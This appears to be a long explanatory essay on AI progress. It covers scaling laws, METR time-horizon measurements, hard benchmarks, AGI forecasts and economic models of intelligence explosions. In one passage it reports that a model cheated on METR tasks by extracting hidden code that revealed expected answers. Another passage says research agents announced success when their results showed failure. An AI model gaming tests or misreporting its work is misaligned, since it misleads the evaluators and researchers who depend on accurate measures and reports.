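Deutsch's own account of human origins creates a further difficulty for him. If creativity arose because it helped people to imitate one another, then a process that rewarded imitation produced the ability to invent as a by-product. Companies train language models largely to imitate human writing, so the same by-product might appear again without anyone aiming for it. Deutsch could answer that our ancestors had few examples to learn from. A child who has watched an adult light a fire three times has to guess what each step is for, whereas a model trained on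 trillions of words may not need to guess. This would be a good answer, but it concerns how much data the models get and gives no reason why nobody could build general AI before having a theory of it.

#### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who expects general AI to come from learning by experience, thinks that attempts to build in a theory of thought have mostly hindered progress. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first tried to give programs a human understanding of the subject, but search and learning, which were simpler and used far more computing power, worked better. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered.

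The history supports Sutton, but all four fields had a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly. Deutsch's objection is about problems for which nobody can specify such a measure in advance. Sutton's lesson also leaves open which general method to use, and he doubts the one the leading companies have chosen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) criticised the hope of building intelligence without understanding it. He recalled a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance describes the person, not the network, and can't make the network work any better. He was right about this, just as people's confusion about heat didn't help steam engines run. However, the post was a poor guide to which methods would succeed. Networks that nobody fully understands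 now translate, recognise images and hold conversations better than any handwritten program. Still, people who don't know why a method works can't easily predict when it will fail.

#### Scaling laws

AI companies have a partial remedy for this in scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

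error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The error measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Increasing N tenfold cuts the middle term by slightly more than half, but no increase in N or D reduces the 1.69. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a similar formula to predict GPT-4's final error accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

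Nobody derived the numbers in the formula from a theory of intelligence, and engineers can use it without one. But the formula gives only a model's prediction error. No general formula shows how low that error must be for a model to do what customers want, such as write a good contract or design a drug. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but on one reasoning task larger models had been getting steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

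Part of the difficulty is that small errors compound, as they do over long tasks. If a task requires a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit that rises to 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent to 90. The ability therefore seems to appear quite suddenly when only complete answers are counted, even if accuracy per digit improves steadily. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of scoring method.

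### Progress without a unit

Steam engineers could measure how good an engine was long before Carnot, an advantage that AI researchers lack. Their measure, called duty, was the amount of water an engine raised one foot for each bushel of coal, and Cornish mines published it every month from 1811. With it, an engineer who had no theory of heat could tell that one engine was twice as good as another.

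AI has many benchmarks but no measure comparable to duty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes two difficulties. People don't agree on what intelligence is, so they can't always agree on which of two systems has more of it. Even if they agreed on the order, they would still need to decide how large the difference is.

His example of the second difficulty is the gap between Elo ratings and the odds of winning, which already complicated Thorstad's argument from chess. Imagine a program whose odds against its original version improve tenfold every year, ignoring draws:

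| Year | Odds of beating the original version | Elo rating | Share of games won against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 2,400 | 91% |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 2,800 | 99% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 3,200 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the odds grow exponentially, the rating rises in a straight line and the share of wins levels off. Ord argues that overall measures of AI have the same problem, so progress can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

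This is awkward for people who expect a runaway, because whether progress "keeps getting faster" depends on the scale used to measure it. A strict mathematical singularity would still appear on a logarithmic or similar scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

Even a singularity can come from the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of a machine's average time between failures. If the machine fails once an hour, then once a month, then never, the average goes to infinity, but only because its success rate has reached 100 per cent. He makes a similar point about the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be bad at learning something new.

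Intelligence has no unit of measurement, so economists who model a runaway usually measure algorithmic efficiency instead, in units of computing power. Ord points out that such models describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion and leave intelligence out. Unlimited computing power might not help much on tasks where nobody can check the output automatically, and Deutsch's objection is strongest for those tasks.

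People who expect bounded progress can't rely on a flattening curve either. Both camps would do better to argue about quantities people already know how to measure, such as the cost of a correct proof or the number of effective new drugs each year.

People who think general AI is far off have the opposite problem, because they have no way to measure how far. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk by Deutsch, lists the claims that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI" and that there is no sign of general AI being imminent. If the first claim is true, rising benchmark scores are no evidence that general AI is near, and the absence of visible signs is only weak evidence that it is far off.

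Deutsch thought in 2012 that only a single idea might be missing. He reasoned that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the recipe must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This doesn't quite follow. As a participant in the LessWrong discussion points out, intelligence might need four ingredients, of which chimpanzees already have three. An engineer starting from nothing would then have to supply all four. In the interview with Sana, Deutsch gives no date for AGI, but says he would like to see some progress on the theory so that he could at least estimate whether the rest will be slow or quick.

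## How close present systems come to doing a researcher's work

Testing whether a system can finish a piece of work requires no theory of intelligence, but in AI research the results depend heavily on the work chosen. On one well-known set of tests, the best systems of 2026 finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two working days. In the daily work of AI companies, they reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take around ten or fifteen minutes.

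### Time horizons

The tests come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. A model's horizon depends on the success rate required. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model usually works several times faster than the person.

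METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cyber security to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

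| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
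| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | not measurable |

The first five rows come from a larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1*. On those figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

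METR warns that any time horizon it measures above 16 hours is unreliable. The horizon is the length of task at which a model fails half the time, so testers need plenty of tasks that the model fails. The January set of 228 tasks had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything, a few lucky or unlucky runs can move its horizon by many hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says this is why the range for Opus 4.6 is so wide (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

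Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs, which show some ability but not the ability to do the assigned task.

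The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by about as much as one person's time differs from another's, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

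In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new measurements that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks needing judgement than at coding.

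#### Half the time, or four times out of five

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most paid work, so METR also gives horizons at 80 per cent success, which are much shorter. On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

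A model with a 50 per cent success rate may still be reliable on some tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned to recognise the tasks at which it always succeeds could rely on the model for those.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with complete instructions and a program can usually score the result. The people METR times have never seen the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less. Models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the comparison to other kinds of task, such as self-driving.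 METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

An unlimited horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at this kind of task. Ord notes that another system might still solve far harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

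### Hard benchmarks that fell quickly

ARC-AGI-3 is one of two other tests that were meant to stay difficult for longer. It is a successor to François Chollet's grid puzzles, and it puts the player in a small game without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

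OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9 per cent for the same model using a different harness, the software that manages a model's memory and passes its moves to the game. OpenAI designed some of that harness's features, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers can't use it. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, but someone who wants to know what Astra can do with good tools has reason to look at the higher one, since people use tools too.

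FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch released it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent fourteen months later, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had since corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43. But the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

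These results are evidence against the prediction that unfamiliar puzzles or advanced mathematics would hold machines back for decades. They are weaker evidence about research, because both tests supply the problem and a way to check the answer. A researcher also has to choose the problem, and may not find out for months whether the choice was good. ARC Prize's organisers also point out that their games are closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect.

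### Trials of research itself

Testers can get closer to the real work by asking a system to carry out a whole project. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra tried this with four machine learning projects, using a chain of six AI agents that each handled one stage, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. Three of the projects failed while the agents were building or evaluating their method. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required every paper to list an AI system as first author.

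The agents fell back on familiar methods, drifted from the plan when it became difficult, lost track of earlier decisions and announced success when the results plainly showed failure. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and the systems were from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, the questions behind two unpublished research projects and asked the original researchers to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. The trial covered only two projects, and researchers may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, it shows that a system can build everything an experiment needs without producing a finding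 that an expert accepts, two abilities that benchmarks tend not to separate.

Other results are more favourable. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working by themselves found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. In some situations, AI also predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed. An automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops generally accept weaker papers than conferences do. However, Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

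The safety problem suited machines because people had already chosen the question, and the agents could measure how good each solution was. METR's November tests included work without that advantage. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers didn't consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 produced test designs that METR called "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier such designs were "clearly below the bar". The scale is vague, but the change shows some progress on a task that no program can score.

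In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models office tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number.

### OpenAI's research intern

The largest test of AI in research is its everyday use at the companies that build it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and assess the results. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

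The words "under human direction" matter in this definition. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the *successful* runs over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи, ніж дослідники*. Real interns need help too, so the name is fair, but a company that wants to run a million AI interns can't have a person step in that often.

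OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in an update of November 2026, counts the tasks that agents finished by themselves:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents did better at communication and analysis than at building research infrastructure. This is a little surprising, since programming is supposed to be what they do best. Company code may be harder than benchmark code because it has to fit with everything else the company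 has built.

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Researchers may have learned what agents are good at, which would raise the success rate even if the models were no better. They may also give harder work to agents they trust more, which could lower the rate.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports their answers. Those who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still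 credited people with all the ideas they named. People don't always remember correctly who thought of something first, but these accounts agree with the other evidence that agents contribute much more to carrying out research than to deciding what to research.

#### Minutes or hours

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that METR's time horizons badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents at Google succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about nine minutes long. For OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

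Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's contractors are new to the code, whereas OpenAI estimates how long its own work would take. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which leaves a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work. The choice of an 80 per cent success rate also matters. OpenAI's agents handle tasks of 16 minutes at that rate, but tasks of two to four hours at a rate of about 50 per cent.

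Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean an agent can replace a researcher for two days, but his figures don't show that agents are of little use. A researcher can discard bad results and try again. If checking takes ten minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time at a three-hour task still saves a good deal of work. It saves much less when checking is slow, as it is for a new research direction.

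### When forecasters expect general AI

None of these systems can do the whole range of intellectual work. Four widely quoted sources differ by more than twenty years in their forecasts of when one will.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. Its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast. The AI Futures Project is a small group that extrapolates trends and models how AI might speed up its own development. Its best-known forecast is the scenario *AI 2027* (2025).

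| Source | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system passes a long Turing test and several exams, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
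| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a shorter list of tests, including a video game | August 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI outperforms the best human programmers, then AI researchers | 2027 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as general AI. Every row of the table could be true at once, because a system that writes excellent code in 2027 might still be a mediocre lawyer in 2045. The institute's date also assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, which its experts gave an 80 per cent chance, and would be later without that assumption.

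The wording of the question can matter as much as the definition. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be about the same. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view, which makes either date hard to take literally.

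Much of the remaining disagreement between forecasts comes from their methods. Surveys collect the judgements of people who may have thought about the question for only a few minutes. Extrapolation is more systematic, but it works only if the trend continues and measures the right thing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's tasks the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. If success on tidy software tasks doesn't carry over to research, the group's forecast dates for such AI will be too early.

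#### How earlier forecasts have fared

Survey forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to write a passable high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. In AI Impacts surveys, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

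Metaculus forecasters changed their minds even more. According to 80,000 Hours, their average forecast for general AI fell from fifty years away in 2020 to five years away in 2024. In 2026 it was about six years away, so the predicted date has recently moved later about as fast as time has passed.

People who follow the field closely have also made benchmark forecasts that were too low. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March she thought this guess was much too conservative.

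*AI 2027*'s benchmark forecasts held up better than its critics expected. After GPT-5's release, a commenter on tdo's thread noted that the scenario's fastest curve put the 80 per cent time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would do eight times better that year. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, a few months behind the curve, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

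But the scenario also had AI completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months. Naam estimates that such tasks are more than a hundred times longer than the real ones that agents at AI companies can do reliably. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts. Survey respondents have thus tended to underestimate how quickly AI would pass tests, while the best-known scenario overestimated how quickly this would lead to useful work.

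Extending the benchmark trend today risks the same mistake. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI does months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. This would take only a few more doublings of METR's time horizon. But on OpenAI's own work, agents would first have to become reliable at tasks that take an afternoon.

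## The conditions under which self-improving research accelerates without limit

Suppose agents become reliable enough to do all the research at an AI company, and the company buys no more chips. Better software would let it run more machine researchers on the chips it has, but each further improvement would be harder to find. Progress would speed up or slow down depending on which effect is stronger, and economists have a standard equation for comparing them.

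### From the Jones equation to r

Charles Jones, the economist who forecasts a slow explosion, published the equation in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

new technology per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour, A is the level of technology already reached, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.7, they make only about 1.6 times as much. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its effect clearer:

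growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. With any positive β, that percentage falls as technology advances unless the number of researchers grows. If research labour grows by 1 per cent a year, technology can keep growing by λ/β per cent a year. The ratio λ/β is called the *return to research effort*, or r. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for technology in general, which give an r of about 0.31.

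In AI research, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, and the researchers can be programs. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains, the amount of AI labour is then computing power, C, multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with C × A gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the last exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises. Progress then accelerates without any more people or chips. This is the same as saying that r is greater than 1. One per cent more research effort sustains r per cent more efficiency, which supplies r per cent more research effort, so the loop returns more than went into it. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which Cunningham and colleagues call the total elasticity.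 It exceeds one in exactly the same cases.)

Suppose that λ − β is 0.2 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. That doubling raises the growth rate by 15 per cent, so each later doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times, in years, form the infinite series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …, which adds up to about 7.7. Efficiency passes every finite level before that date, so the date is a singularity. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

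| λ − β | Tenth doubling takes | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |

The three cases differ less at first than the word "singularity" suggests. A thousandfold improvement takes 20 years if progress is fizzling out and about six if it is running away. The gap becomes very large only later, when the equation is least likely to hold.

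The size of r doesn't determine how sharply progress accelerates, either. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, r is 2. If they are 0.9 and 0.7, r is about 1.3. But λ − β is 0.2 in both cases, so the doubling times shrink in the same way.

Buying more chips raises C, which speeds up growth at every level of A. But it does not change λ − β, so it brings a runaway no closer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model.

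The equation also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. At a λ of 0.7, going from 10 to 20 researchers makes progress 62 per cent faster, and so does going from 10 million to 20 million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if people can divide the research into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. If λ falls as the workforce grows, it may drop below β and end the acceleration. The article still says that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

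### Improvement comes in rounds

The calculation so far treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain in efficiency immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a company has to finish an improvement before it can use it. In August 2026, Ord showed that this delay makes a singularity much harder to reach.

Suppose that the new technology produced each year equals the square of the level already reached, starting from a level of 1. If improvement is continuous, the level goes to infinity after exactly one year. If it comes in yearly rounds, the level is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after five years. The level is still finite on every date, and a steeper rule would not change this, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any date and each adds a finite amount.

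A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. The *generation time*, the time each round of the loop takes, must shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total stays finite. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.

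The improvements must also sum to infinity, but this condition is much easier to meet, since adding the same small amount in every round is enough. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the process meets both conditions. Even a system that improves enormously in every round will not reach a singularity if its rounds shrink too slowly.

Ray Solomonoff's imaginary chip designers, who run on the chips they design, meet both conditions. Their first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so chip speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose no round can take less than a month, because a factory still has to make the chips. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round takes one month. After four years the chips are only 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles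 every month, or grows 4,096-fold a year.

With a floor of six months, the chips are 16 times as fast after four years and then improve fourfold a year. Growth eventually becomes exponential in both cases, but a thousandfold improvement then takes less than a year with the lower floor and five years with the six-month floor. Predicting how disruptive such a process would be therefore requires knowing the floor.

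Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but designing a better main training stage takes months, and replacing the current method of printing the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so an agent that keeps rewriting its harness without changing the underlying model will probably soon run out of useful changes.

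Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about shortening the rounds. They accept that training each new system could take months, and that a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once. But better algorithms have made both training and experiments more efficient in the past, so they think a company might keep shortening them. The company would have to choose between using a gain in training efficiency to train an equally good model faster and using it to train a better one in the same time. Halving a three-month training run ten times would bring it down to about two hours. That leaves room for a lot of acceleration before training reaches any minimum time, though people or machines would still have to test each model.

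Burtsev quantifies how the delay limits acceleration, using a reproduction number like the one used to study epidemics. The number is above one if a small gain in AI research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, even though further progress is harder. The effect of a gain can multiply by at most this number in each cycle, however much research a company does. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months.

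A falling doubling time is therefore not enough to show that a singularity is possible. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and successive models improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from a year to six months and then to three, but the generation time is still a year.

Companies begin new rounds of improvement before earlier ones end. They work on training methods, chips and harnesses at once, and some improvements come into use every week. Ord finds the same result for a continuous process like this, in which each improvement takes effect after a fixed delay. Growth can be faster than exponential, but there is still no singularity, because growth can't become infinite in a finite time.

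### Four phases and six ceilings

If each round improves AI by about the same percentage, Ord expects a runaway to have four phases. In phase 0, people do the research and progress is exponential. In phase 1, machines take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. In phase 2, the rounds can't get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, but faster than in phase 0. In phase 3, AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

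Only phase 1 is a runaway in the precise sense of self-sustaining acceleration. Phase 2 could be more disruptive, because progress is then at its fastest even though it has stopped accelerating. Ord adds that a constant speed-up could be dangerous too. If machines made AI research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year.

The height at which the curve levels off could depend on any of several ceilings:

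- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and would be unable to predict some chaotic systems.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star, and expansion to others would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program for the same computer.
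- **Training data.** Much of what people know has never been put into words, so a very intelligent system could still lack skills that depend on it.
- **The starting system.** The first AI in the chain may have flaws that stop the process earlier than any of these limits.

Ord points out that an explosion might end well before the first of these ceilings, although writers sometimes tacitly assume that it would continue until then and produce something close to omniscient. Different explosions could also stop at different levels, depending on where they began. In Burtsev's model, research eventually becomes hard enough to bring the reproduction number back below one, but a major scientific advance could raise the ceiling and start another period of self-amplification.

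### What automation does to a whole economy

Everything so far concerns a loop inside AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) asked what would happen if machines gradually took over tasks throughout the economy, including research. The second Jones is Charles Jones, who published the equation for new technology. They proved their results for simplified economies, so the results are only as reliable as the assumptions.

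Suppose first that research consists of many tasks and that doing more of one can't easily make up for less of another. If machines take over some of the tasks and then automation stops, the work still done by human researchers limits overall progress. Research gets a one-off boost, but long-run growth doesn't change as long as ideas keep getting harder to find.

If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year, long-run growth settles at a higher, steady rate. This is true even if the number of researchers is fixed, because they can concentrate on fewer tasks. With 1,000 researchers and 100 tasks, there are 10 people for each task. Once machines do 90 of the tasks, there are 100 people for each of the remaining 10. Effort per task keeps growing exponentially, much as it would if the number of researchers grew, but ideas also become harder to find, which keeps growth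 from accelerating.

Complete automation of research has a very different effect. Aghion and colleagues prove that it can make income infinite in a finite time, even if people still make all the goods. In their example, K is the stock of machines, all of them doing research, and the yearly supply of new ideas is K × A^(1−β). Better technology makes workers more productive, which allows them to build more machines. With units chosen to keep the algebra simple, and ignoring wear and tear, workers build A new machines a year. The two growth rates are then

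growth rate of ideas = (K/A) × A^(1−β)

growth rate of machines = A/K

Multiplying the two growth rates cancels K and leaves A^(1−β). Ideas must eventually grow faster than machines. If both grew at the same rate, K/A would stay constant, so machines would grow at a constant rate while the growth rate of ideas kept rising, which is a contradiction. Since ideas grow faster, the square of their growth rate exceeds the product A^(1−β), and the rate itself exceeds A^((1−β)/2). If β is below 1, this exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises with A at least as steeply as in the earlier case of a positive λ − β, producing a singularity.

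The condition β < 1 is the same as the earlier one, that λ is greater than β, because this equation makes no allowance for machines duplicating effort and so λ is 1. But with MacAskill and Moorhouse's β of 2.4 for technology in general, the economy in the proof would not explode. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of economic research on advanced AI, similarly conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not cause it alone.

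They are more confident about automating production, since machines could then build more machines. Aghion and colleagues also consider the case where machines make all the goods while technology advances at a steady pace. Each generation of machines can then build the next one faster, so the economy's growth rate rises without limit, but income remains finite on any given date.

Aghion and colleagues also show that a singularity doesn't always require complete automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so that plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, automating half of the tasks in research and half in production can be enough, provided β is about 0.5 and ideas raise output strongly. Automating half would not be enough at the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti later used, because the tasks left to people would hold back everything else.

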